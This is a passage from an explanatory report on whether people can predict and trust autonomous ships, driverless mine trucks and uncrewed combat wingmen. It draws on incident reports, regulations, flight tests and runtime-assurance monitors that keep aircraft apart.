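The report calls for standards under which all autonomous ships follow a common set of rules and handle traffic as professional mariners would. These aims can conflict. Some Norwegian ferry captains told Aalberg that they wait for large cruise ships even when the ferry is the stand-on vessel, because a ferry turns more easily and the cruise ship's crew expects the ferry to wait. An autonomous ferry that followed the COLREGs strictly would hold its course and surprise the cruise ship's crew. Thomas Porathe, who studies ship navigation at the Norwegian University of Science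 and Technology, wants autonomous ships always to follow the COLREGs so that other crews can learn what to expect, according to a summary of his work, *MASS, the COLREGS, and Automation Transparency*. That would help visiting crews most, since they know the COLREGs but may not know the local custom.

### The MASS Code

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, adopted its first code for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) in May 2026. According to Marine Link's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships*, the term ranges from ships with automation and a crew on board, through remotely controlled ships, to ships that make their own decisions.

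The MASS Code applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the minimum size as 500 gross tonnage. The Code supplements the existing rules. The draft included chapters on risk assessment, software, alerts, watchkeeping, safety of navigation and remote operations, according to Marine Link's *MSC 111 Expected to Adopt MASS Code* (2026). The master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even from ashore.

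The Code does not cover passenger ferries or small fishing boats, where many of the Norwegian seafarers with the least trust in autonomy work. These seafarers may still encounter ships that the Code covers.

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out the steps towards binding rules. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee was due to consider the framework for an experience-building phase in December 2026. During this phase, the IMO will collect and analyse data on how the Code works and identify what needs changing. Work on a mandatory version is planned for 2028. The IMO expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030, and it would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

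The Code is goal-based, so it sets the level of safety a ship must reach and leaves much of the method to the builder. This suits a technology that is changing quickly, but two ships could meet the same goal while one turns 18 minutes before the closest approach and the other turns at six. Porathe asks in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* whether words such as "early" and "substantial" now need numbers. A fixed number would make turns easier to foresee, but no single distance suits both a harbour and the open ocean. One compromise would be to publish each ship's settings, or to limit them to a narrow range for each type of water. The experience-building phase could help to choose that range if it gathered reports from officers on ships that meet autonomous ones, as well as from the autonomous ships' operators.

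### Marking autonomous ships

Regulators could also require autonomous ships to identify themselves. The summary of Porathe's work describes an "A" on the ship's symbol in AIS, the system by which ships broadcast their identity and position, and a purple masthead light at night. The COLREGs already prescribe special lights and shapes for vessels that cannot manoeuvre normally. A July 2022 article in Marine Link argued that governments would have to amend the COLREGs to add signals for autonomous ships, because the rules allow only narrow exemptions.

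An officer who saw that a ship was marked as autonomous would know not to count on it following local customs or on someone looking out of the bridge window. Conceição and colleagues called for clear identification because their simulator results were clearest for unidentified vessels. If autonomous ships are left unmarked, officers who know that such ships are about may start to treat any ship as possibly autonomous and give all of them more room.

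The same experiment also supports the argument against marking, because participants tended to keep farther from a vessel when they knew it was uncrewed. In open water, a give-way ship that passes a mile farther off loses only a little time. The extra caution is more dangerous on a stand-on ship, whose officer may turn early and disrupt the autonomous ship's planned manoeuvre. In a narrow channel, keeping farther away could take a ship towards shallow water or other traffic. Some officers might instead cut across the bow of a marked ship because they expect the software to give way. Nobody has yet measured these effects among experienced merchant officers.

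The Swedish simulations raise a different objection, that the mark would give officers too little information. A ship showing the purple light might turn at 18 minutes or at three, and officers who had been surprised by one such ship might then keep away from all of them. *Safety of autonomous shipping* recommends that ships transmit their intended routes so that they can avoid close encounters. A route would also show an officer on a stand-on ship whether and when the other ship is going to turn. It would help less if the software kept changing the route, as Wärtsilä's did in some of the simulations. Marking is still worthwhile, because without it officers may become just as cautious around all traffic, but it will help them much more if marked ships behave alike.

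## Driverless trucks and crewed vehicles in mines

Researchers have recommended that autonomous ships transmit their intended routes, and some open-pit mines already do something similar with the driverless trucks that haul ore and waste. The trucks share roads with crewed water carts, graders and light vehicles (mostly cars and pick-ups), and a screen in the crewed vehicles shows where nearby trucks are about to go. Even so, in 2014 a driverless truck in Western Australia turned into the path of a water cart whose driver did not know the truck would turn.

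### How the trucks share the road

A central control system holds a digital map of the mine's roads and assigns each truck a route. Workers called builders draw the roads on this map, and controllers supervise the trucks from a control room that may be far from the mine. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) quotes a controller who said that one controller and one builder look after about 25 trucks.

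Screens in crewed vehicles show a "permission line" ahead of each driverless truck, marking the path it is about to take. Crewed vehicles in the trucks' area broadcast their positions, and the system projects a protective boundary around each one. If that boundary crosses a truck's path, the truck brakes. In an emergency, it applies all its brakes and goes into what operators call exception mode. Trucks also have obstacle-detection sensors, and they stop if they lose communications.

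The boundary protects a vehicle only while the vehicle is broadcasting its position. In October 2018 an autonomous truck stopped on a ramp, and a worker went to recover it, started it and drove off in manual mode. The truck took some time to begin broadcasting, and the worker had no way of knowing this. Another autonomous truck was passing from behind, out of the worker's view, and could not stop before the two trucks collided. According to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, every component had worked as intended.

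### The 2014 collision

The water cart collision happened on the night shift of 16 August 2014. Canadian Mining Journal's *Western Australia launches code for autonomous mining systems* identifies the site as BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a control room operator directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and the loop existed in the control system, but nobody had put up a sign, marked the intersection on the ground or told drivers what it was for.

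The water cart was coming the other way. Its driver presumably expected the truck to go straight on, since nothing on the road suggested a turn. The driver realised where the truck was going too late to get clear. The truck detected the cart in its path but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The collision significantly damaged the truck and caused minor injuries to the driver.

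A rough calculation shows why automatic braking was not enough. Suppose the truck takes one second to respond and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. From 40 km/h, it needs about 42 metres and six and a half seconds to stop. A water cart approaching at the same speed would cover another 73 metres in that time. Unless the cart's driver also reacts, the truck has to start responding when the two vehicles are still about 115 metres apart. If the truck turns across the cart's path at a shorter distance, only the driver can prevent a collision, and the driver needs to know about the turn beforehand.

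The cart had a screen for monitoring the truck's path. The regulator concluded that the driver "was not fully aware" of the path, but did not explain why. The driver may not have looked, may have misread the screen, or may have looked before the turn appeared. Each would need a different remedy, such as an audible warning, a clearer map or an earlier display of the route.

The truck was reliable because it followed its assigned path exactly. It was predictable to the operator who had assigned the loop, but not to the driver. The regulator blamed inadequate change management, the procedures that ensure that a new road in the control system also appears on the ground and that drivers know about it.

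A similar mismatch occurred in May 2018, when an autonomous drilling rig crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working because someone had updated its boundary incorrectly in the control system. The workers called the control room, which stopped the rig about 15 metres from a crewed rig. In both cases, people relied on what they could see on the ground while the machine followed a map that did not match it, and better steering or obstacle detection would not have corrected the map.

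### Trouble with the screens

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed 53 summaries of incidents with autonomous trucks that Western Australia's regulator published for January 2010 to May 2021. In 18 of the incidents, a crewed vehicle entered a truck's permission line and made the truck brake, and seven of those 18 ended in a collision. Harmless crossings are less likely to be reported, so the true share of crossings that end in a collision is probably much lower.

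Several drivers had looked at the screen and still had a near miss or collision. One driver, dazzled by a lighting tower at night, checked an intersection on the map, misread a truck's position and stopped three metres from it. Another could not find a truck's permission line and zoomed out to look for it, and by then the truck's headlights were turning towards the vehicle. A third was concentrating on a screen mounted between the front seats and did not notice a truck until the two vehicles were about to meet. A water cart driver saw a truck on the screen and judged that there was enough room, but the truck's wheels locked when it braked and it hit the cart.

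As they approached an intersection, these drivers had to find the truck on the map, work out where it was going and look up again. At 40 km/h, a vehicle travels 22 metres during a two-second glance at the screen.

Some drivers may also trust the trucks too much. In January 2018 a driverless truck was turning right at an intersection, with its permission line showing the turn, when a light vehicle came the other way. The truck stopped, but the light vehicle drove on and passed less than 10 metres in front of it. The driver did not report the incident, which was discovered in replays of recorded data. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think the driver probably expected the truck to stop. If so, the driver predicted the truck's behaviour correctly and relied on that prediction to take a risk.

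It is dangerous to rely on a truck to stop on a wet road. Ten of the 53 summaries describe trucks losing traction. In one case, a truck slid about 20 metres after braking hard on a road recently wetted by a water cart. Controllers cannot see the state of the road and depend on people in the pit to tell them when trucks should slow down. A light-vehicle driver who has often seen trucks stop on dry roads may trust them too much just after a water cart has passed.

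### When a stopped truck starts again

A stopped autonomous truck may start again when no one in the pit expects it. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a case from December 2019 in which two autonomous trucks stopped, as designed, after a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed. Two workers went to recover the trucks manually. Meanwhile, others deactivated the light vehicles nearby, which removed the protective boundaries that had been keeping the trucks stationary, and both trucks drove forward. One worker, who had just climbed into the cab, braked and switched to manual mode. The other, who was about to board, stepped out of the way.

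The trucks were in exception mode, so they could resume driving once the obstruction cleared. The workers could approach safely only if the trucks were suspended. Lights on the trucks showed their mode, but the workers did not check the lights. Earlier communication faults may have made the workers less wary. The Patriot launchers in 2003 posed a similar problem, because people had to remember how one setting would change the effect of another.

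Two other collisions followed communication failures. In February 2019 a truck belonging to the mining company Fortescue lost its wireless connection while reversing. When the connection returned, the truck detected a parked truck behind it and at first stayed still, but then reversed into the parked truck. At the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, an autonomous truck hit a crewed excavator. Australia's Mining Monthly reports that the inspectorate found no equipment defect and told mines to review how they restart after communication outages. Stopping is a sensible response to a lost signal, but people nearby also need to know what will make the truck move again.

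### Are the mines safer?

Published comparisons of driverless and crewed trucks differ widely. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) analysed 998 incidents at one Western Australian mine. Between the 2014 and 2018 financial years, crewed trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours driven and driverless trucks averaged 866, about 11 percent fewer. The most common hazard was driver awareness for crewed trucks and road conditions for driverless trucks.

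Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same study as showing that the overall incident rate at Jimblebar fell by more than 90 percent over the four years in which autonomous trucks arrived. Both figures could be correct, for example if driverless trucks had many incidents at first and few later. But if the two kinds of truck had similar rates throughout, most of the fall must have come from other changes at the mine. Rio Tinto, another mining company, has reported about a tenth as many near-collisions at its autonomous sites as at its crewed ones. That figure covers only near-collisions rather than all incidents, and Rio Tinto has invested heavily in the trucks.

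### Separation by rule

In 2015, Western Australia approved a code of practice for autonomous mining, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*. The code took 18 months to develop, so work on it began before the Jimblebar collision, but several of its recommendations address the same failures. It recommends keeping autonomous machines apart from crewed ones where possible and considering separate roads for light vehicles. Where autonomous and crewed vehicles have to mix, mines should control who enters the area and set rules for how vehicles interact. Mines should also log changes to the control system and teach everyone on site to recognise when a machine is not behaving as intended. Courts can use the code as evidence, but a mine may follow another method if it is at least as safe.

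The department ranks controls that remove a hazard above procedures that people have to remember. A driver on a separate road does not have to predict or trust an autonomous truck. But separation is not always possible. A water cart has to work on the roads that the trucks use, and a truck has to pull up beside an excavator to be loaded. Excavators still had operators when Australia's Mining Monthly wrote about the Goonyella collision, because no manufacturer had successfully automated loading.

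Entry rules also work only if people follow them. According to the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly incident report* (2023), a loader operator waiting to be guided into an autonomous zone followed a supervisor's vehicle in instead. The supervisor heard the loader, signalled to its operator to pull over and led it out. Nobody was hurt. At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, crewed machines were supposed to stay out of any strip where a semi-autonomous bulldozer was working. In May 2019, an excavator clearing loose rock reached the back of an active strip, where a bulldozer hit it.

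Workers also do many small jobs that keep the trucks moving safely. *From truck driver to systems engineer* (Pascoe, 2023) reports interviews with 25 employees at a Western Australian mine, who described building the virtual mine, clearing objects that trucks had detected, calling trucks in to be loaded, and finding local solutions to situations the designers had not foreseen. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues review other interviews, in which controllers had expected automation to make their work easier but found it harder. Some went six hours or more without a break. A tired controller may forget to tell drivers about a new loop, so staffing affects how predictable the trucks are to people in the pit.

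### How much of this depends on trust

The number of autonomous trucks has grown quickly. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 at surface mines in July 2026, including 3,843 in China. The total includes trucks equipped to run autonomously that may not yet do so. Mining Technology reports that GlobalData counted 2,090 in China and 1,024 in Australia in July 2025. The incident reports and interviews described here come mainly from Australia, so they cover conditions for a minority of the world's fleet.

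Autonomous mining vehicles are concentrated in a few places. *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025) reports that ten of the almost 300 mines in GlobalData's count had 30 percent of all the autonomous, autonomous-ready and remotely operated machines counted. *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* (Evans) reports that more than 90 percent of Rio Tinto's trucks in the Pilbara, an iron ore region of Western Australia, are autonomous. The Roy Hill mine finished converting all 78 of its trucks to autonomous operation in late 2025.

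These numbers are weak evidence of whether drivers trust the trucks. A mining company buys the trucks, decides which roads they use, and employs or contracts the people who drive near them. A grader driver who distrusts the trucks can slow down at intersections, complain or leave, but cannot switch off the fleet over a personal doubt. Some employees at the Boddington gold mine left rather than retrain when autonomous equipment arrived, though possibly for reasons unrelated to trust. Buying a system is a much better indication that it will be used in a mine than in an air force whose pilots can leave an autonomous wingman on the ground.

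Trust still affects how people drive around the trucks. Drivers may wait at every junction and hold up production if they trust the trucks too little, or cut in front of one if they trust them too much. Since mines can replay the movements of trucks and nearby vehicles, researchers could measure how much room drivers leave the trucks and whether it shrinks with experience.

Ships at sea lack most of the conditions that make this possible. Nobody decides who may enter the open ocean, and no employer can require every fishing crew to carry a transmitter or attend a training course. All the trucks at a mine can follow the same settings, whereas autonomous ships from different builders may turn at different times in the same situation. A large ship also cannot stop within tens of metres, as a truck usually can when its system is uncertain.

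Armed forces can train their crews and order them to work with a machine. They can also close airspace to their own aircraft, though not to the enemy's. But an enemy can jam the communications the machines depend on, and can find crews by the position broadcasts meant to protect them. Even without jamming, trucks in mines have moved unexpectedly after a wireless fault. An aircraft that loses its link also has to keep flying, so its crewed partners need to know in advance where it will go.

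## Uncrewed wingmen beside crewed fighters

When a conventional drone loses its radio link, it follows a fixed, pre-approved routine, so nearby crews can know where it will go. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) that the US Air Force is buying are harder to predict even when the link works, because a fighter pilot gives a CCA a general order and its onboard software chooses the manoeuvres. Military pilots disagree about how predictable those choices need to be.

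### From order to manoeuvre

In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed an Anduril YFQ-44A, a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), in flight. According to Airforce Technology, the pilot sent broad tactical commands, and the jet's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat. The Air Force has not disclosed what the manoeuvres were or which software chose them.

SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* describes an earlier test, in February, in which an F-22 pilot ordered an MQ-20 to fly combat air patrols, change its waypoints and respond to simulated threats. The MQ-20 is an older General Atomics drone that stands in for future CCAs. In a test the previous October, the pilot used a tablet, which a General Atomics executive admitted is really hard to manage while flying a fighter and operating its weapons.

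Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* describes two layers of software in each CCA. Flight autonomy belongs to the airframe and keeps it flying safely. Mission autonomy, or the "AI pilot", works out how to carry out an order and sends commands to the flight layer. The Air Force owns the standard that connects the two, so one aircraft can use different companies' mission software. In February 2026 a YFQ-44A switched in flight from Shield AI's Hivemind to Anduril's Lattice. To a pilot flying alongside, the aircraft would look the same after such a switch, even though different software was deciding how to carry out orders.

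A pilot on the ground flies the MQ-9 Reaper, and another crew can ask that pilot what the aircraft will do next. Military Times' *Air Force unit executes test of Anduril's semiautonomous combat drone* quotes an Anduril executive as saying that the YFQ-44A has "no operator with a stick and throttle". In April 2026 airmen used a laptop to upload its mission plans, start its taxi and take-off, and give it tasks in flight. They knew what tasks they had set, but the software chose the turns. A lost-link routine is more predictable than a remote pilot or the YFQ-44A's software because its actions are fixed in advance, but it cannot adapt to anything its designers did not foresee.

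Only a human operator can decide to release a weapon from a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), according to the official DVIDS release *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026). The aircraft can then carry out the firing sequence within limits the pilot has set. If that safeguard works, a crew flying beside a CCA has more reason to worry about a collision than about a missile.

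### Repeatable, or correct and unexpected

Mark Jbeily, a Navy F/A-18 pilot who teaches tactics at Naval Air Station Lemoore in California, wants uncrewed wingmen to meet the same standard as human ones. An aviator's wings show that the wearer has completed a training pipeline and will behave in a predictable, standardised way. In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, Jbeily asks for "repeatable, consistent" behaviour and a thorough debrief on why the wingman acted as it did. Simulation can provide much of the training, but Jbeily thinks pilots also need to fly with the real aircraft, just as they fire real missiles on test ranges before going to war.

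Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, thinks operators should expect surprises and judge each one on its merits. Existing procedures treat an unexpected action as a malfunction. That suits rules-based software, which should do only what it was programmed to do. But the software on a CCA can find a workable solution that nobody programmed, so an unexpected action may be correct.

He gives the example of a patrol area that loses one corner. A human pilot would barely have to adjust the route. The software might cut across instead of following the new boundary, because that covers more ground. The pilot who ordered the patrol would see an odd route that might be better.

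Search proposes an "agent manual" that would apply to every aircraft using the same control software. It would rate tasks by how hard they are for the software, which can differ greatly from how hard they are for people. A pilot who has spent 20 years supporting ground troops in an F-16 might struggle to switch to bombing missions in a B-2. Software trained to support troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to the same support mission in an area of another shape. The manual would therefore divide missions into tasks, such as staying inside a boundary or timing a weapon release. For each task, it would compare the day's conditions with those in training and give the probability that the software will act in a certain way. It would also raise the difficulty rating when the pilot has little time to give commands.

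Establishing those probabilities would take a great deal of testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that the software fails at a task less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. A simulator can supply that many, but live flights probably can't. The simulator's figure holds in real flight only if real sensors produce similar data, and Search warns that they may not. He also points out that a bug in the latest update can undo any amount of good training.

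The two pilots disagree less than they seem to. Repeatable software does the same thing whenever the same situation comes up, but it can still surprise a pilot who has never seen that situation. Jbeily could accept the wingman that cuts the corner if it would do so again in the same situation and someone could explain why. Their views conflict more when the software changes its behavior because of differences in the data that are too small for the pilot to notice.

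Updates cause a similar problem, because each one may make a pilot's experience with the previous version less useful. Human wingmen also change with practice, but more gradually. The Air Force wants to improve the mission software continually in response to operators' reports, and the two-layer design lets companies do this without changing the flight software.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, holds a view closer to Jbeily's. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he wants pilots to be able to assess the software's inputs and outputs intuitively. The commander of the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which develops tactics for CCAs, would like a language model to explain the software's choices after each flight, although the explanation would depend on what the aircraft recorded.

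### A good surprise or a fault

In a few seconds, a pilot can correct the software's course without knowing why it turned, as Search did on the software's first live flight. The software had to hold an altitude and airspeed and work out which way to turn to stay inside a mapped area. When it made an inappropriate turn, Search commanded a heading that the team had planned in advance, to reduce the risk of a midair collision. An expert on the software was on call, but operators in combat will not have one.

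The pilot in the opening example is one kilometre from a wingman and closing at 200 metres per second, which leaves five seconds before a possible collision. If the pilot takes one second to notice the wingman's turn and two to find the reason on a display, two seconds remain to decide, send a command and wait for the wingman to respond. The displayed reason may also be wrong. If the wingman's sensors have produced a false contact, as happened when the Navy's uncrewed ships encountered rain clouds, the pilot will see traffic that isn't there, and the turn will look sensible.

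The pilot can do better by comparing the risk of ignoring a surprising turn with the risk of overriding it. Suppose that four out of five surprising turns are correct. If the pilot ignores a faulty turn at this range, the chance of a collision is one in ten. If the pilot overrides a correct turn, the chance that the wingman hits other traffic is one in 1,000. Collisions would then occur in 2 percent of cases if the pilot always ignored surprising turns, and in 0.08 percent if the pilot always overrode them. The pilot should therefore override, even though this will be a mistake four times out of five.

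In crowded airspace, overriding can be the worse choice. If overriding a correct turn also carries a one in ten chance of a collision, always overriding leads to a collision in 8 percent of cases, four times as many as never overriding. Nobody can estimate these chances in five seconds, but testers could do so before the flight and give pilots a rule for each task and distance, which may be the best use for Search's manual.

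A pilot can more realistically judge a wingman's unexpected action on its merits when the wingman is far away. Jbeily expects some CCAs to fly dozens or even hundreds of miles from the pilots who direct them. At 50 miles and the same closing speed, the pilot has more than six minutes to watch the wingman or check what it has detected.

### A monitor that overrides the planner

Engineers can protect the pilot from a wingman's bad turn without anyone having to find its cause. They put a simple program that they can check thoroughly in charge of a complex one that they can't. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes such a system. The primary controller, which may be a neural network, flies the aircraft most of the time. A monitor detects when the aircraft is about to break a safety limit, and a switch then hands control to a backup, which performs a manoeuvre that engineers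 have already verified.

Auto GCAS is an example, with its roll and pull-up as the backup. The Boeing 777 airliner is another. *Certified Control* (2021) explains that the 777 runs a complex controller alongside a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. This keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits.

The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to work. Let v be the speed at which two aircraft are closing, t₁ the delay before the wingman responds, t₂ the time it needs to escape, and m the minimum distance between them. If the aircraft might keep closing at full speed until the escape is complete, the monitor must act at distance d:

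d = v × (t₁ + t₂) + m

At a closing speed of 100 metres per second, with a one-second delay, four seconds to escape and a minimum distance of 150 metres, d is 100 × (1 + 4) + 150, or 650 metres. The table shows how d changes with closing speed.

| Closing speed (metres per second) | Distance at which the monitor must act (metres) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 175 |
| 50 | 400 |
| 100 | 650 |
| 200 | 1,150 |

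A wingman can therefore fly in formation 200 metres away as long as it closes slowly. In the opening example, the jets were closing at 200 metres per second, so the monitor would have had to act while they were still more than a kilometre apart. The pilot would have faced the five-second decision only if the jets had begun closing that fast at the last moment.

The crewed aircraft can cause that sudden change. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) sets out requirements for a flight test in which a neural network would fly as wingman. A monitor had to ensure safety for "reasonable" speeds, turn rates and altitudes of the lead aircraft. In the worked example, the monitor acts when the aircraft are 650 metres apart. If the lead pilot turns towards the wingman at that moment and the closing speed rises to 150 metres per second, the aircraft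 need 750 metres for the delay and escape alone. Engineers could assume the worst turn the lead might make, but the monitor would then act earlier and interrupt more safe manoeuvres. The engineers of Auto GCAS faced the same trade-off in preventing collisions with the ground.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace checking the backup in advance. In the paper's case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16s and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

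Another method limits the primary controller gradually, so that the aircraft need not break away suddenly. The software, called a control barrier function, limits the closing speed to a constant times the distance remaining above the minimum separation. If the constant is 0.2 per second and the minimum is 150 metres, a wingman at 650 metres has 500 metres remaining and may close at up to 100 metres per second. At 400 metres, it may close at only 50 metres per second. A pilot might find this steady slowing easier to anticipate than a sudden turn.

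*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes simulations of the method on the X-62A, a modified F-16, with a neural network flying it and another aircraft in its path. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes using the method on the real aircraft.

A working monitor limits how close the wingman comes. It does not help the pilot predict which way the wingman will turn while it is farther away, and the escape maneuver can surprise crews who have not learned which direction it goes. The limit also depends on the monitor having accurate positions for both aircraft and data on any third aircraft in the way.

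The monitor also does not ensure that the wingman does its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such filters focus on collisions and similar dangers, not on whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. A wingman could stay within every limit and still leave the pilot alone in a fight, which is another reason not to rely on it.

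### Learned software against a crewed F-16

Two years before the first CCA flew, the Air Force had software fly the X-62A, a Test Pilot School aircraft, in hard manoeuvres against a crewed fighter. It ran the programme with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The software had learned to fly through training instead of following rules that people wrote. Earlier versions had beaten human pilots in all five of their simulated dogfights, but they had not yet learned to stay within safety limits, including those that stop a pilot from breaking the aircraft.

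Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. It flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks that September, starting with defensive manoeuvres to build confidence that it was safe, then attacking and flying nose to nose. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives the closest approach as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour.

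Two safety pilots aboard the X-62A monitored its systems and switched between versions of the software. They could disengage the software at any time but never had to during the dogfights. It is not clear whether 1,200 miles per hour was the speed of one jet or the speed at which the two were closing. If the jets had been closing at that speed on a collision course, 2,000 feet would have left just over a second before impact. A safety pilot could not have assessed an unexpected turn in that time, so safety at the closest point must have depended mostly on the software and on how the team had planned the passes.

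TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that engineers also reprogrammed the software almost daily, changing more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over the 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. Even if the safety pilots had never needed to take over in 21 flights of a single version, the true takeover rate could still be as high as 13 percent of flights, at 95 percent confidence. Because the flights were spread across many versions, they provide less evidence about any one of them.

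Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, said that its purpose was to build trust in AI and that the test had shown the software could be flown safely. The claim is fair for flights with safety pilots aboard and engineers nearby. But officials would not say how often the software won, and the published accounts do not include the opinions of the pilots in the opposing F-16. Those pilots' views would be the most relevant to CCAs, because they had to manoeuvre close to software they did not control.

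*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes a similar test with the Swedish Gripen fighter. Software called Centaur flew one Gripen, again with a person on board to supervise, against another with a human pilot. A CCA has nobody on board, so a person can take over only from another aircraft or from the ground, through a link that can fail.

### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, General Atomics' CCA, crashed shortly after takeoff from the company's airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The company paused flights the same day, according to its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026).

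A joint review by the company and the Air Force traced the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). An autopilot uses these figures to work out how far to move the control surfaces. Both change gradually as the engine burns fuel and suddenly when the aircraft releases a missile. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the autopilot was a new, high-performance design for this aircraft. Engineers corrected the software, and the aircraft's first flight after the crash was on 20 May, the day before the company announced it, according to Defense One (2026).

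The mission software was not at fault. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) notes that the autopilot belongs to the separate flight layer. Pilots may therefore keep trusting the "AI pilot", much as F-16 pilots who blamed Auto GCAS faults on hardware could still trust its software. Pilots can also accept a specific, corrected error more easily than one nobody can explain.

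For a crew flying close by, however, it hardly matters which layer fails. The two layers are also not independent in flight. If a monitor correctly commands a turn away from the lead aircraft, but the autopilot is using the wrong value for the centre of gravity and moves the controls too far or not far enough, the aircraft may not turn away as intended. Engineers who verify the monitor therefore also have to verify the flight software that carries out its commands.

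Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversaw the Air Force's fighter purchases, saw the crash as support for taking risks in testing so that squadrons face fewer later. Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* quotes him as saying the Air Force had "pushed the envelope, identified a risk, learned from the data". He also noted that the Experimental Operations Unit had flown the YFQ-44A that same week. His argument is reasonable for a test over the desert with nobody aboard, but it also means that crews should not fly close to a new version until testers have had time to find such faults.

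### Software or an empty cockpit

Some of the reluctance to work with a CCA may have nothing to do with its software. Unlike a crewed fighter, a CCA has software choosing its manoeuvres and nobody on board. Some other aircraft differ from a crewed fighter in only one of these ways.

| Aircraft | What chooses the manoeuvres | Person aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed fighter | Pilot in the cockpit | Yes |
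| MQ-9 Reaper | Pilot on the ground | No |
| X-62A in the 2023 tests | Software | Yes |
| CCA | Software | No |

Macdonald and Schneider asked US ground controllers and observers whether they preferred crewed aircraft or drones such as the Reaper, which a human pilot flies remotely. When the enemy was close and the risk of hitting friendly troops was high, almost 90 percent preferred crewed aircraft, according to a passage from the two researchers' first article quoted in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018). None of the drones was autonomous, so a large part of that preference must come from the lack of a pilot on board or from other differences between the aircraft.

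One of those differences is how much the pilot can see. Responding to the survey, CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, wrote that drone pilots have a sharp but narrow "soda straw" view, while a pilot in a cockpit can look around. It argued that better drones could solve many of the troops' concerns. A troop commander who distrusts the narrow view might accept a drone with a wider camera, but a commander who wants the pilot to share the danger would not.

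Anderson and colleagues, several of whom had flown armed drones, rejected the survey's conclusion altogether. They objected that about half of the Marine controllers were aircrew from crewed aircraft, and that the survey also included observers, who are not qualified to control air strikes. They also cited what controllers did in the fight for the Libyan city of Sirte, where more than 70 percent of Reaper strikes were "danger close", near enough to put friendly troops at significant risk, and some landed within 25 metres of them.

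Those strikes are strong evidence that troops relied on Reapers when their lives were at stake, but weaker evidence of what the troops would have preferred. Anderson and colleagues explain that the bombs on most fighters were too large to use that close to friendly troops, whereas a Reaper carried small, precise missiles. A controller who wanted a pilot overhead might still have called the Reaper because it had the right weapon. Most of the strikes also came after the survey, so attitudes may have changed.

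Contact with drone pilots may have affected controllers' preferences. Controllers who had spoken to drone pilots more than average were about twice as likely to prefer drones or have no preference (p = 0.11), and those with more experience of drones preferred them slightly more often (p = 0.31), but neither result was statistically significant. On average, controllers had used drones for only 20 percent of their strikes and had met the drone's crew beforehand only 6 percent of the time, so few had much contact with drone crews.

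If meeting the pilot helps, it will not help in the same way with a CCA, because nobody flies it from the ground. The fighter pilot who directs it could partly take that role, since ground troops could talk to that pilot, who might be overhead and sharing their danger. A human wingman who turned the wrong way would also be risking their own life, but a CCA has nobody on board, so the fighter pilot lacks that reassurance.

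Evidence about distrust of autonomy has to come from other sources. In the later survey for the Modern War Institute, officers' trust fell when a technology used lethal force autonomously, but CCAs do not have permission to do that. A direct test could have pilots fly beside the X-62A several times, with the same people aboard it each time but either its software or a human in control. If the pilots kept farther away only when the software was flying, autonomy would be the cause. Testing the effect of an empty cockpit would require an aircraft that can fly without safety pilots or anyone else aboard.

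### Buying ahead of the crews

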